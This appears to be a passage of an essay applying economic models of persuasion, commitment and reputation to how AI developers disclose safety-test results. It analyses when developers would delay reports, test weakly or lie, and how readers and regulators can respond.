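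With a delay of two releases, readers' doubt reaches only 19%, slightly below the 20% they would accept. A randomised alarm uses this margin. The developer stays silent for the first two releases. At the third, if the line is unsafe, it raises an alarm with probability 33%. At each later release, if the line is unsafe and there has been no alarm yet, it raises one with probability 36%. These probabilities bring doubt to exactly 20% each time readers hear no alarm. At the fourth release, for instance, doubt rises from 20% to 28% before readers learn whether there is an alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28 × 0.357 = 10%. Out of 100 cases, 90 therefore have no alarm, and the line is safe in 72 of those, or 80%. A test that catches an unsafe line 36% of the time would have the same effect.

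| Rule | Expected releases accepted | Expected unsafe releases accepted | Readers' net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reports | 2 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Immediate report of every failure | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Report two releases late | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Randomised alarm | 11.11 | 2.11 | 0.55 |

A line produces nine safe releases on average before it becomes unsafe. With immediate reporting, readers accept only those nine. With the two-release delay, they also accept exactly two unsafe ones. The randomised alarm gains the developer only another tenth of an accepted release, so a plain delay is almost as good for the developer and much easier to explain. Ely shows that when time runs continuously rather than in separate releases, a delay can hold readers' doubt exactly at the limit they will tolerate, and is the best policy for the developer.

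No rule can beat the randomised alarm. At release n the line is still safe with probability 0.9ⁿ, and readers accept only when they are at least 80% sure it is safe, so the chance that they accept cannot exceed 0.9ⁿ ÷ 0.8, or 1 if that is smaller. Adding these limits over all releases gives 11.11. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, use the same kind of bound to study what they call the greedy policy. Under this policy, the sender says nothing while people are already willing to act, and otherwise releases the least information that makes action as likely as possible now. They prove that the policy is optimal whenever there are only two conditions, such as safe and unsafe, no matter how much the sender cares about the future. Their proof assumes that the condition can always change back, so the result for a line that stays unsafe permanently comes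 from Ely.

Under the randomised alarm, readers benefit exactly as much as they would with no reports. The reports lead them to accept about nine more releases, but the harm from the unsafe ones cancels the benefit from the safe ones.

### How to read a late report

Under a delayed rule, silence today is evidence only that the line was safe some time ago. Readers can use the length of the delay to work out how uncertain to be, but if they don't know it, they will probably be too confident. This is true whether or not the developer chose the delay. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned the long gap before it reported its missing bioweapon filters, but a reader who knew that such faults could take most of a year to surface should have given less weight to every report in between.

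The lag that readers can tolerate depends on the risk per release. At 5% per release, a delay of four releases keeps doubt just under 19%. At 15%, readers will accept a delay of only one release. It also matters whether the developer counts the lag in releases or in months. A six-month lag covers two releases if the developer ships every three months, but six if it ships monthly. With a 10% risk at each release, doubt would reach 47% after six releases. A promise to disclose problems "in the next periodic report" therefore loses value as releases speed up. I would want a deadline that comes before the next release.

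Developers also announce repairs. In Ely's analysis of a situation that can recover, the sender's best policy after bad news is to announce every real recovery and some false ones. Suppose a developer has reported that its line is unsafe, and there is a 10% chance of a repair before the next release. The developer's best rule is to give the all-clear after every real repair and in about 3% of the cases where the repair has failed. One all-clear in five is then false, which is again the most that readers will tolerate.

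With more than two conditions, the developer may prefer to say nothing for a while even though readers are refusing its model. In a counterexample by Renault and colleagues, one bad condition is so mild that readers will accept the model given only a slight chance of the good condition, while another is severe. At the start the condition is almost certainly severe, but it tends to become mild. Revealing information early wins acceptance in a small fraction of cases and loses the rest, while waiting one round can win acceptance about half the time. A developer halfway through fixing a serious flaw is in a similar position. But the greedy policy fails only in fairly extreme cases. In the three-condition version that Renault and colleagues analyse most closely, it fails only if the sender is very patient, conditions rarely change, and the two bad conditions are almost equally bad.

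### How far ahead the developer must commit

At each release, the randomised alarm is also the rule that gets that release accepted most often, given what readers already believe. A developer that can commit to the current test before seeing its result, but can promise nothing about later tests, would therefore still choose it. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) describes Ely's result as showing that long-term commitment is worth essentially nothing when the sender faces a sequence of short-lived audiences.

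That fits customers who decide about each model as it appears, but not a regulator deciding whether to order a product off the market. The regulator can wait for more information, and will if it expects some. Orlov and colleagues study this case using the example of a drug company that runs trials while the regulator considers a recall. The company wants the recall later than the regulator does. If the company can fully commit to a disclosure policy, its best one is to promise to disclose everything at a later date, which gives the regulator a reason to wait.

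When the company cannot bind itself, that promise is credible only if the two sides' interests are close. In the last period before a final decision, a company that wants the drug kept on sale however harmful it is will disclose just enough to prevent a recall, which gives the regulator nothing of value. The regulator foresees this and has no reason to wait. If some results would make the company itself want a recall, it will disclose fully in those cases, and waiting makes sense. So when a developer asks a regulator to leave a model available until a full evaluation is ready, the regulator should ask which results would lead the developer to withdraw the model voluntarily. If none would, the regulator should act on what it already knows.

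In this model, a strongly biased company releases small amounts of information whenever a recall is close, rather than staying silent, but these releases leave the regulator no better off on average. Orlov and colleagues argue that this gives companies a reason to hand trials to outside contractors, since delegating future tests in effect commits the company to them. An AI developer could do the same by giving an independent evaluator a fixed schedule of tests and the right to publish the results. The incentives change when the company wants a decision sooner than the regulator does, as a developer seeking approval would. The regulator then waits for information that it knows the company will be tempted to release, and in the equilibrium Orlov and colleagues describe, the company discloses everything at once.

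Small steps may also be easier to sustain than large ones. In one application in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), a sender can move the goalposts a little at a time without any commitment.

Reading a safety report takes effort, which readers will make only if they expect to learn something. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) adds this cost to a model in which producing information also takes time and the sender cannot commit to future tests. If the listener expects little, he acts without waiting, so the sender tries whatever might persuade him at once, which is not worth waiting for. If the listener expects a lot, the sender keeps informing him, because stopping would only make him wait longer. When the costs are small, the outcome can fall anywhere from the sender's ideal to full disclosure, but persuasion can always fail completely. The model involves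 one fixed fact and one final decision, so it describes a single approval better than a stream of releases, but it suggests that readers who stop expecting anything from system cards may get worse ones.

### Promises that bind only some of the time

No developer is certain to keep a promise about its reporting. Executives can override the policy or invoke an exception, and a commercial deadline may leave staff no time to follow it. Min, and separately Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, have studied senders whose commitment holds only with some probability. Zhang and Li (2026) build on this work in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*. They find that such a sender can produce exactly those reporting patterns in which messages it would not choose freely appear no more often than its promise binds it.

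Let ρ be the probability that the promise binds in a given release. Readers know ρ but cannot tell whether the promise binds in that release. When it doesn't, the developer publishes a pass whether or not the model is safe, so unsafe models pass at least 1 − ρ of the time. Readers will tolerate a rate of at most 37.5%, so ρ must be at least 62.5%.

| Probability that the promise binds | Unsafe models passed when it binds | Models accepted per 100 |
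| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 37.5% | 75 |
| 80% | 21.9% | 75 |
| 62.5% | 0% | 75 |
| Below 62.5% | no rule works | 0 |

The less reliably a developer keeps its promise, the stricter the promised rule must be. If the promise holds 80% of the time (ρ = 80%), the rule can pass only 22% of unsafe models when it applies, to make up for the times when it doesn't. At 62.5%, the developer has to be completely honest whenever the promise binds it. Just below 62.5%, no promise can persuade readers, and the number of models they accept drops from 75 to zero. If the developer promises full honesty and keeps the promise 80% of the time, readers do well, accepting 68 models, of which 60 are safe.

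The relevant ρ is the chance that the developer keeps its promise when the result is bad. A developer with a safe model would publish a pass whether or not it was bound, so we can't learn ρ from a long run of kept promises about safe models. We learn more from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity than from any number of reports that a model stayed below a threshold, although a company may not mind advertising how capable its model is.

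Readers could estimate the reliability of reports from past cases. Zhang and Li assume that a trusted certifier publishes a sample of earlier messages together with the truth about each. They show that readers then need only the overall record of what each message turned out to mean, and don't have to learn which messages were bound. Their result requires that the developer cannot influence the sample, that the truth about each past case becomes known, and that the same reporting process continues afterwards. Safety reporting is far from meeting the last two conditions, because nobody later establishes whether each model was acceptably safe, and each new generation brings new tests and abilities.

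### Cheating that leaves the totals unchanged

Sometimes readers cannot check any single report but can see how often the developer publishes each kind. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender cannot gain by tampering with its messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same. In the running example, the developer's best rule produces 75 passes and 25 fails. Readers would notice if the developer issued more passes. The only change they could not detect is a swap, in which the developer fails a safe model and passes an unsafe one in its place.

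Whether a swap benefits the developer depends on what it gains from acceptance. We have assumed that it gains as much when a safe model is accepted as when an unsafe one is, so it gains nothing by swapping. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure policy is credible in that case, and the full-commitment results still hold as long as readers can observe the frequencies.

The result is fragile, as their used-car example shows. Thirty percent of a dealer's cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the dealer would pass all the good cars and three in seven of the bad ones. But the dealer gains less from selling a good car than a bad one, because a good car is worth something to keep. It can therefore fail the good cars, pass an equal number of additional bad ones, and still show buyers the promised 60% pass rate. Buyers foresee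 this and buy nothing. A school that grades its students, by contrast, gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, so a similar swap would hurt it and its grades stay credible.

AI developers could be in either position. A developer that expects to pay for the harm an unsafe model does prefers to have its safe models accepted, like the school. But if the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it more profitable, the developer gains more from having an unsafe model accepted than a safe one, like the dealer, and readers can no longer rely on the frequencies.

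Detecting cheating from pass rates also takes many releases. A developer that honestly followed the 75% rule would report ten passes in a row about 6% of the time, so a reader would have to see eleven before the probability fell below 5%. A developer that cheated less often, passing 85% of its models, would have only an even chance of being caught by that standard after about fifty releases. The underlying share of safe models would also have to stay constant, and the developer would have to state the expected pass rate in advance. The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for individual models, not pass rates for a series. Monitoring pass rates is close to useless as a substitute for commitment with flagship models, but it might work for a developer that releases hundreds of small variants and tests each in the same way.

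### Private tests with verifiable results

The selective publisher from the previous section ran many tests in private and showed readers only a favourable one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) examines what happens when readers fully expect this. A sender can run some number of tests, and only the sender knows how many. It designs them freely, sees the results, and discloses whichever it likes, but cannot falsify them. Arieli and Stewart find an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as it would with full commitment.

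In our example, suppose the developer can always run one test and has an even chance of being able to run another after each one, so it can run two on average. It designs a test that every safe model passes, repeats it as often as it can, and publishes a single pass if it gets one. For readers to stay 80% sure after seeing a pass, an unsafe model must get at least one pass 37.5% of the time, which means it must pass each individual test with probability 23%. A reader who believed the published test was the only one would be 87% sure. A reader who allows for hidden repetitions is 80% sure and accepts the model, so the developer again gets 75 models accepted. The published test has to be stricter if readers suspect more repetitions.

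This is the developer's best outcome, and readers again gain nothing from it. It also depends on several conditions:

- *The developer can always run at least one test.* This is plausible for a flagship model and less so for its variants. In the example, readers refuse any model without a result, so if a tenth of releases went untested, acceptances would fall to 67.5.
- *Readers have a response that the developer likes no better than the outcomes under its best rule.* Refusing the model serves this purpose, as it does whenever the developer simply wants acceptance.
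- *The developer does not yet know whether the model is safe when it designs the tests.* Developers learn a good deal during training, so this holds only in part.
- *The tests are independent of each other once the truth is given, and the developer can make them as strict as it needs.* Repeated runs on one model tend to share the same blind spots. Nobody yet knows how to build a test for misalignment that every safe model passes and exactly 23% of unsafe ones do.
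- *Readers can verify the result and see which test produced it.* Companies often fall short here, as Wan and colleagues found.

Readers must also know roughly how many tests a developer could have run, and the equilibrium depends on how they would react to disclosures they never expected to see. Arieli and Stewart extend the result to a stricter standard, in which those reactions must fit the evidence disclosed, but only under a further condition on how readers can punish unexpected disclosures. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei independently study a similar model with a still stronger notion of equilibrium. They identify cases where the sender cannot reach the full-commitment outcome, even though the sender in their model does commit to a public test.

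## Whether reputation can keep a developer honest

A developer that has not bound itself to a reporting rule may still follow one, because readers who catch it lying will stop believing it. How well this deters lying depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered and how much the developer cares about later releases. The numbers in this section are again illustrative.

### When a lie doesn't pay

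In the running example, suppose a model has failed its safety test and only the developer knows. If the developer reports the failure, readers refuse the model and the developer gains nothing from this release. If it reports a pass, readers accept the model, which is worth 1 to the developer. The detection probability, d, is the chance that readers discover the lie before the next release. If they do, they ignore whatever the developer later says about safety. They are then only 60% sure that each new model is safe, and they need to be 80% sure to accept it, so they refuse every one.

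A developer that stays honest gets 60% of its later releases accepted. The next release is worth δ (the discount factor) times as much to it as this one, the release after that δ², and so on. Its future is therefore worth 0.6(δ + δ² + …), or 0.6δ/(1 − δ). A lie destroys this with probability d, so honesty pays if

0.6dδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which is the same as δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.6d). It is enough to consider a single lie, because a developer that gets away with one faces the same choice at its next failed model.

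Outsiders can also mistake an honest pass for a lie, with probability f. This lowers the future value of honesty, because an honest developer may lose readers' trust anyway. The required discount factor rises to 1/(1 + 0.6(d − f)), so detection deters lying only to the extent that outsiders catch lies more often than they mistake honest reports for lies.

| Detection probability d | Required δ, no mistakes | Required δ if outsiders wrongly condemn 10% of honest passes |
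| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Exposure deters lying less when it comes late. If a lie is certain to come out, but only just before the third release after it, the developer has nothing to lose by also lying about the two releases in between. The required δ then rises from 0.63 to 0.80.

Readers can deter a developer from lying by refusing its releases temporarily. At δ = 0.9, refusing the next two is enough if the lie is certain to come out. If the probability that it comes out, d, is 0.5, they must refuse five. If d is 0.2, they must refuse 25, which is effectively permanent for a flagship model line.

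### Estimating d and δ for a real developer

One can estimate d by multiplying the chances that outsiders find the fault, that they can show the developer's report was false when written, and that they publish before the next release. If these chances are 60%, 50% and 70%, d is only 0.21.

Different evidence bears on each:

- *Finding the fault.* Can outsiders use the model freely, and does the system card describe the test well enough to repeat it? Wan and colleagues found that it often doesn't.
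- *Showing that the report was false.* This usually takes internal records or a member of staff who will talk. Evaluators with access to unpublished material, such as those OpenAI has agreed to admit, raise this chance if they are free to publish.
- *Publishing in time.* Past corrections, such as Anthropic's over its missing bioweapon filters, show how long a false statement can stand. Nothing suggests a lie in that case, but a lie about the same filters could have lasted as long.

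Counting known false statements isn't enough to estimate d, the share that get detected, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Two independent reviews of the same old reports would help. Suppose one team finds 10 false statements and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's 8, which suggests that it found about half of all the false statements, so there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 14 of them, or 70%. That percentage will be too high if both teams find the same easy cases.

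Some detection methods cannot catch certain lies. For instance, readers who watch only a developer's overall pass rate will never notice the swaps that Lin and Liu describe.

δ is the chance that the developer will still be releasing models next time and still need the same readers' approval, reduced for the wait and for any fall in what the next release is worth. Evidence for estimating it includes the company's cash, the share of its revenue from returning customers, and whether it expects to be sold. The person who signs the report may have a shorter horizon than the company. An executive with a 20% chance of leaving before the next release has a δ of at most 0.8, and would need a d of at least 0.42 to stay honest.

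The chance that outsiders expose a lie and the developer's discount on future releases must be measured over the same interval. If a developer starts releasing monthly instead of twice a year, outsiders have less time to expose a lie before the next release, but the developer also discounts that release less because it comes sooner.

These estimates will be rough, so I would solve the condition for the minimum d, the chance that outsiders catch a lie. At δ = 0.9, honesty requires a d of about 0.19. It is easier to judge whether outsiders would catch one lie in five than to estimate d exactly.

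### How readers come to trust a developer, and how it can use that trust

The condition shows when honesty can last, assuming readers believe the developer to begin with. If they never do, the developer has no reason to be honest, and their distrust is justified. To explain how a distrusted developer becomes trusted, reputation theory assumes that readers are unsure what kind of developer they face.

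*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. That person can show reliability only through actions, so they benefit from building a record of accurate information. They can also benefit from later using the trust they have earned to deceive. A long run of honest reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a developer planning one profitable lie would produce the same run. The danger is clearest at a last release, when there are no future releases to protect (δ is zero) and no probability of detection is high enough to deter a lie. An unusually valuable release creates the same temptation.

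*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more hopeful result. It considers a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once but see all previous play. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is of a kind that always follows the fixed strategy it would most like to commit to. Then a patient enough player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit.

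The running example shows why patience matters. Suppose the truth about every model comes out, and readers start with a 1% belief that the developer is the kind that always reports honestly. They refuse a pass only if they expect the developer to pass more than 37.5% of its unsafe models, and so to admit to less than 62.5% of them. While they are refusing, each admission therefore raises their belief that the developer is the honest kind at least 1.6-fold. Ten such increases would take the belief from 1% to above 100%, so readers must start accepting passes after at most nine admissions. With 40% of models unsafe, nine admissions take more than 20 releases on average.

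The theorem applies to games in which both sides move at once, and Levine and Fudenberg note that it needs changing when different strategies can look the same to observers. This matters for safety reports because honest and dishonest developers report safe models in the same way. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, describes a starker case in which buyers must decide whether to trust a seller before it acts. A seller they refuse has no chance to show good behaviour, and the standard results don't guarantee it anything. An AI developer is slightly better placed, since it can publish a failure even when nobody is buying.

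### Why reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when outsiders see a player's behaviour only imperfectly, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for acting against its short-term interest. Suppose readers were sure that even an ordinary, self-interested developer would report honestly this time. Then nothing they saw would change their view of whether the developer was ordinary or committed to honesty. Its reputation would not depend on its report, so it would have no reputational reason to be honest. An ordinary developer must therefore lie now and then, and those lies leave traces that eventually show readers it is not committed to honesty.

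This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg, who ask what a very patient player earns over its whole life, counted from the start. Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask what happens in the end. Cripps and colleagues also assume that every signal can follow every action, so readers sometimes mistake an honest report for a lie or a lie for an honest report. If readers could never mistake an honest report for a lie, a single report that looked like a lie would prove that the developer was an ordinary one. Once readers know that, any honesty that remains must depend on a condition like the one at the start of this section.

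Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something renews the uncertainty about a player's type, such as the possibility that the type will change. AI companies change their leaders, owners and safety teams. A change of management gives a distrusted developer another chance, but it also means that a trusted developer's old record should count for less.

### What a public record can enforce

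If reputation works, it may serve readers better than commitment, under which the developer's best rule left them with no net benefit. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that reputation alone can't support such a rule, which passes some unsafe models and fails others. The developer would follow it only if it were indifferent between passing and failing an unsafe model, so it would have to lose as much from later refusals as it gains now from each unsafe pass. Lying therefore gains it nothing overall, and its best average is the 60 acceptances per 100 models that it would get from full honesty, which leaves readers with the whole benefit.

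Reputation works less well when outsiders make mistakes. In Best and Quigley's example, a third of a seller's goods are high quality, and each buyer leaves a public review that is correct with probability p. Buyers punish bad reviews by ignoring the seller for a while, but some bad reviews follow honest sales. The seller's best average payoff is (2p − 1)/(3p), which is 0.33 when reviews are perfect and 0.25 when they are 80% accurate, so reviewers' errors cost even an honest seller a quarter of its income.

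An earlier version of *Persuasion for the long run* proposes publishing less of a seller's record. An aggregator collects many reviews, tests whether too many are bad, and shows buyers only a good or bad rating. A seller that fails gets a bad rating for a fixed time. Pooling reviews makes a wrong verdict rare. Buyers must not know when the next test is due. If they did, they would disbelieve a seller that had already done well enough to pass, because it could safely lie. The published version finds that coarse records of this kind can support, without loss, any outcome the seller prefers to making unsupported claims.

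An independent body could rate AI developers' reporting in this way if it could eventually check the truth of enough reports. It would also have to set the pass mark carefully, because the same rating system can enforce either nearly full honesty or something close to the developer's favourite reporting rule, under which readers gain nothing.

### Developers that dislike lying

Lying may hurt some companies even without damaging their reputation, because founders object or staff would resign. If lying reduces the developer's payoff by c, the discount factor required for honesty falls to (1 − c)/(1 − c + 0.6d). With d = 0.2, a loss worth half an accepted release (c = 0.5) lowers it from 0.89 to 0.81.

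Readers can't see how much a developer dislikes lying. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models senders who all gain from lying but dislike it to different degrees, and readers who learn whether each past report was true. The most a patient sender can earn depends on its own dislike of lying and on the strongest dislike that readers think possible. Suppose the state is good 30% of the time and readers accept a report only when they are at least 50% sure that it is. A sender with no scruples can persuade them 30% of the time if they know it has none. That rises to 49% if they think its dislike of lying might offset as much as half its gain, and to 58% if they think it might offset nine tenths. The last figure is close to the 60% that the sender could reach if it could commit in advance to a reporting policy. An unscrupulous developer therefore gains when readers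 believe it might have scruples, and it gets the extra acceptances by lying.

Pei also finds that such a sender can be worse off if readers think it might be so ethical that it would never gain by lying. Moderately ethical senders could then do well by imitating the strictest ones. This limits how often they lie, which makes it harder for unscrupulous senders to lie and still pass as moderately ethical.

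In his companion paper on trust and betrayal, sellers rebuild their reputations after exploiting them. In the equilibria that are best for a patient seller, any seller whose cost of good behaviour is neither the highest nor the lowest possible behaves well just often enough in the long run to make trust worthwhile. Given our readers' stakes, that means behaving well four times in five. Readers can reasonably forgive such a seller, but their gains and losses cancel out.

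### When the record misses most lies

These models mostly assume that readers understand how the record came about. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) instead studies buyers who take a public honesty score at face value. The score counts every honest admission of low quality but only the detected lies. If a developer lies about half its unsafe models and outsiders detect 20% of the lies, the record will show five honest admissions for every detected lie. The developer's score will be 83%, although it was honest about only 50% of its unsafe models.

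The table applies their formulas to the running example, in which 60% of models are safe and the detection probability is 0.2. The first column gives the median certainty that readers require.

| Belief at which the median reader accepts | Best lying rate if readers trust the score | Best lying rate if readers correct for missed lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13% | 0% |
| 67% | 42% | 0% |
| 50% | 63% | any rate does equally well |
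| 33% | 79% | 100% |

The sender in this model lies even though it is as patient as possible, caring only about its long-run average. It can still benefit from lying occasionally because a detected lie lowers the score only a little instead of ending acceptance. With a median of 80%, complete honesty becomes the sender's best policy once outsiders detect at least 25% of lies.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also ask whether a sender should build up its score and then exploit it, as in Sobel's account. When the score changes slowly, such cycles are no better for the sender than holding the score at one well-chosen level. Cycles are better when demand is seasonal. Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers trust the score and don't claim that this trust is an equilibrium, but the assumption fairly describes anyone who judges a developer by the scandals that reached the news.

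### Will readers punish?

In most of these reputation models, each reader acts once and has no reason to punish anyone. Readers who no longer believe a developer refuse only because refusing leaves them better off. Customers who need the AI model may not be better off refusing, even if they no longer believe the developer.

As before, a safe model is worth +1 to the reader and an unsafe one −4. Suppose that having no model is worth −k. A model from a developer caught lying has a 60% chance of being safe, so accepting it is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average.

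| Cost k of going without | Model the developer admits is unsafe | Model from an exposed liar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | refuse | refuse |
| Between 1 and 4 | refuse | accept |
| Above 4 | accept | accept |

Readers in the last row don't affect the developer's honesty, because they buy its models no matter what it reports. Readers in the middle row undermine its honesty. They would reject a model that the developer admitted had failed, which gives it a reason to lie, but they go on buying after the lie comes out. They even buy more, since they now accept every model instead of only the 60% that an honest developer would have passed.

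Suppose a share s of readers is in the top row and the rest are in the middle one. The honesty condition becomes

d(s − 0.4)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

At d = 0.5, the discount factor δ needed to keep the developer honest is 0.77 if every reader would refuse an exposed liar, 0.83 if 80% would, and 0.91 if 60% would. If only 40% would refuse, no discount factor is high enough, because exposure no longer hurts the developer.

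Competition can help. If a rival offers a similar model and reports honestly, readers in the middle row can reject the dishonest developer's model and use the rival's instead. If every rival has lied too, these readers have no honest developer to switch to, and they may reasonably choose the most capable model.

Readers might also react to one developer's lie by distrusting the whole industry. This can lead an honest developer to give up on honesty, because it may lose readers' trust even if it never lies. Suppose it has four rivals, each with a 5% chance of being caught lying before the next release. The chance that readers still trust it by then is at most 81%, which reduces a δ of 0.9 to 0.73. At d = 0.5, that is too low to make honesty the better choice.

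Some evidence suggests that an audience with money at stake responds to a better record. In 2002, a self-regulatory body for American securities dealers made brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. According to studies that Best and Quigley cite, the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. But investors can act on distrust within minutes and at little cost, while a company that has built its software around one AI model may need months to switch. Ordinary readers may also react differently from investors, since the receivers in Jin and colleagues' laboratory study gave silence too much credit.

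The most useful evidence about a particular developer is how readers of its disclosures responded to its last serious correction. Cancelled contracts, delayed approvals or customers moving to a rival would show that exposure harms the developer. If sales carried on as before, reputation probably won't keep it honest, however good the detection is, unless customers thought the error was an honest mistake.

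## Where rising capability breaks the incentive to report honestly

A developer that would report a failed safety test today may have good reason to hide one later, because the numbers in the honesty condition change as its models improve. All the worked numbers in this section are illustrative. In the first example, lying is plainly a mistake. Outsiders catch half of the developer's lies before the next release (d = 0.5), and the developer values the next release at 90% of this one (δ = 0.9). While readers trust it, its later releases are worth 0.6 × 0.9/0.1 = 5.4 ordinary releases. A lie has a 50% chance of destroying that value, so the expected loss is 2.7 releases, and the gain is one.

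### How far each number can move

In general, honesty pays if

V ≤ p × d × (1 − q) × δ/(1 − δ)

V is the value of getting this release accepted, as a multiple of the value for an ordinary release, and p is the share of models that are safe. q is the chance that this release ends the contest between developers, so that its developer no longer needs readers' trust. In the table, only one number changes at a time, and the others keep their starting values.

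| What changes | Starting value | Honesty fails if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of this release, V | 1 | above 2.7 |
| Detection probability, d | 50% | below about 19% |
| Chance that this release ends the contest, q | 0% | above about 63% |
| Share of models that are safe, p | 60% | below about 22% |

A model far ahead of anything rivals sell could well be worth as much as three ordinary releases, though only until they catch up. The detection probability d has less room to fall than the table suggests, because the earlier worked estimate put it at only 21%. It may drop further if each generation of models needs new tests.

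A developer might stop needing trust because customers have no alternative left, or because a government takes over its most advanced work. The 63% limit applies to a one-time chance. If every release carries the same chance of ending the competition, a chance of 14.5% is enough to make lying the better strategy.

More capable models may also fail safety tests more often. If only 30% of models are safe instead of 60%, the expected loss from a lie halves to 1.35 releases, because an honest developer would get fewer later models accepted. The developer would also be tempted to lie about seven releases in ten instead of four.

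Several small changes can together make lying worthwhile even if none of them would alone. If this release is worth 1.5 ordinary ones, the chance of detection falls to 35% and the share of safe models falls to 45%, the expected loss from lying is 0.45 × 0.35 × 9 = 1.42. This is less than the 1.5 gained by lying, so the developer lies.

Readers who know that a release is worth four ordinary ones will expect a developer with an unsafe model to lie about it, so they will distrust a reported pass. A developer with a safe model may then lose its most valuable release yet. One remedy is to let a developer release to only part of the market based on its own report, and to the rest only after the model passes a test that the developer does not control. If a full release is worth 4, access to two thirds of the market is worth 2.67, just under the expected loss of 2.7 from lying.

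### When growth makes honesty easier

Rising capability also makes later releases more valuable, so a developer has more to lose by lying. If each release is worth 5% more than the one before, the expected loss from a lie rises from the value of 2.7 ordinary releases to about 5.2. At 10% growth, it rises to nearly 30. A sudden jump in value also preserves the incentive to report honestly, provided that the jump lasts. If this release and all later ones are worth three times as much as before, the gain from lying triples to 3, but the expected loss triples to 8.1.

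A developer may gain by lying about a release's safety when that release is worth much more than those that follow it. Lying becomes worthwhile if the value of releases falls steadily by about 14.5% each time, or if a single release is worth three ordinary ones. A model that could automate AI research is a plausible example, since it might give its developer a lead that rivals never close, and the developer would then have little use for a good reputation.

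Such a model might also speed up releases. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one sign of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If releases come five times as fast and outsiders investigate at the same pace as before, the chance that they catch a lie before the next release falls from 50% to about 13%.

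The effect of faster releases on honesty depends on why the developer discounts its future. If it prefers money sooner, a shorter wait between releases raises the discount factor δ to about 0.98, and the expected loss grows to about 3.6 releases. But if δ is 0.9 because each new release brings a 10% chance of being overtaken for good, δ stays the same and the expected loss falls to 0.7 releases.

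### Why a costly threshold rewards not finding the capability

So far the developer has decided only whether to report a failure, but safety frameworks also attach an action to the result, sometimes a halt. This raises a problem now called time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in a 1977 paper on economic policy. A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when it has to be carried out. One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build houses there anyway, the government does better by protecting them, so people who foresee this build.

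A promise to halt at a dangerous capability has the same structure. A developer gains trust by making the promise while the capability is years away, and gives up nothing at that point. Once the capability arrives, the developer has already benefited from that trust and would only lose by halting. Continuing may then be the better plan, even for managers who made the promise sincerely.

The running example shows how long a halt a developer would accept. Suppose the rule applies only once. A developer that reports the finding loses this release and must skip some later ones. Its future is worth 5.4 ordinary releases if it skips none, 3.9 if it skips three and 3.5 if it skips four. If it hides the finding, it gains one release now and has an even chance of keeping a future worth 5.4, for an expected total of 3.7. It will therefore report the finding if it must skip at most three later releases.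 If the present release is worth two ordinary ones, it will report only if it must skip at most one.

A developer can also avoid the halt without lying by testing less thoroughly. Suppose 40% of models have the dangerous capability. A thorough test finds it in 90% of those models and a weak test in 40%, and neither test raises false alarms. Choosing the thorough test raises the chance of a halt from 16% to 36%. Each additional halt comes from a capability the weak test would have missed, so the developer benefits from the thorough test only if a missed capability would harm it more than a halt. That becomes less likely as halts get longer.

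The developer that chose the weak test can then report the result accurately. Outsiders have no false statement to expose, so the honesty condition gives no protection. Readers who know which test the developer used can still respond sensibly, because a pass on the thorough test means the model is 94% likely to be safe, while a pass on the weak one means it is only 71% likely, below the 80% that readers require.

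OpenAI's framework leaves room for this kind of choice. If a model reaches Critical capability in any of the three main risk categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, uses test scores and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it has discretion over when to order deeper testing. OpenAI acknowledges that any attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a modest effort can produce a reassuring result.

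OpenAI's conduct over Astra is the best evidence against this pessimistic account. On 7 August 2026, before its stronger safeguards were ready, the company said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and kept many other research jobs stopped until they met new security rules. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

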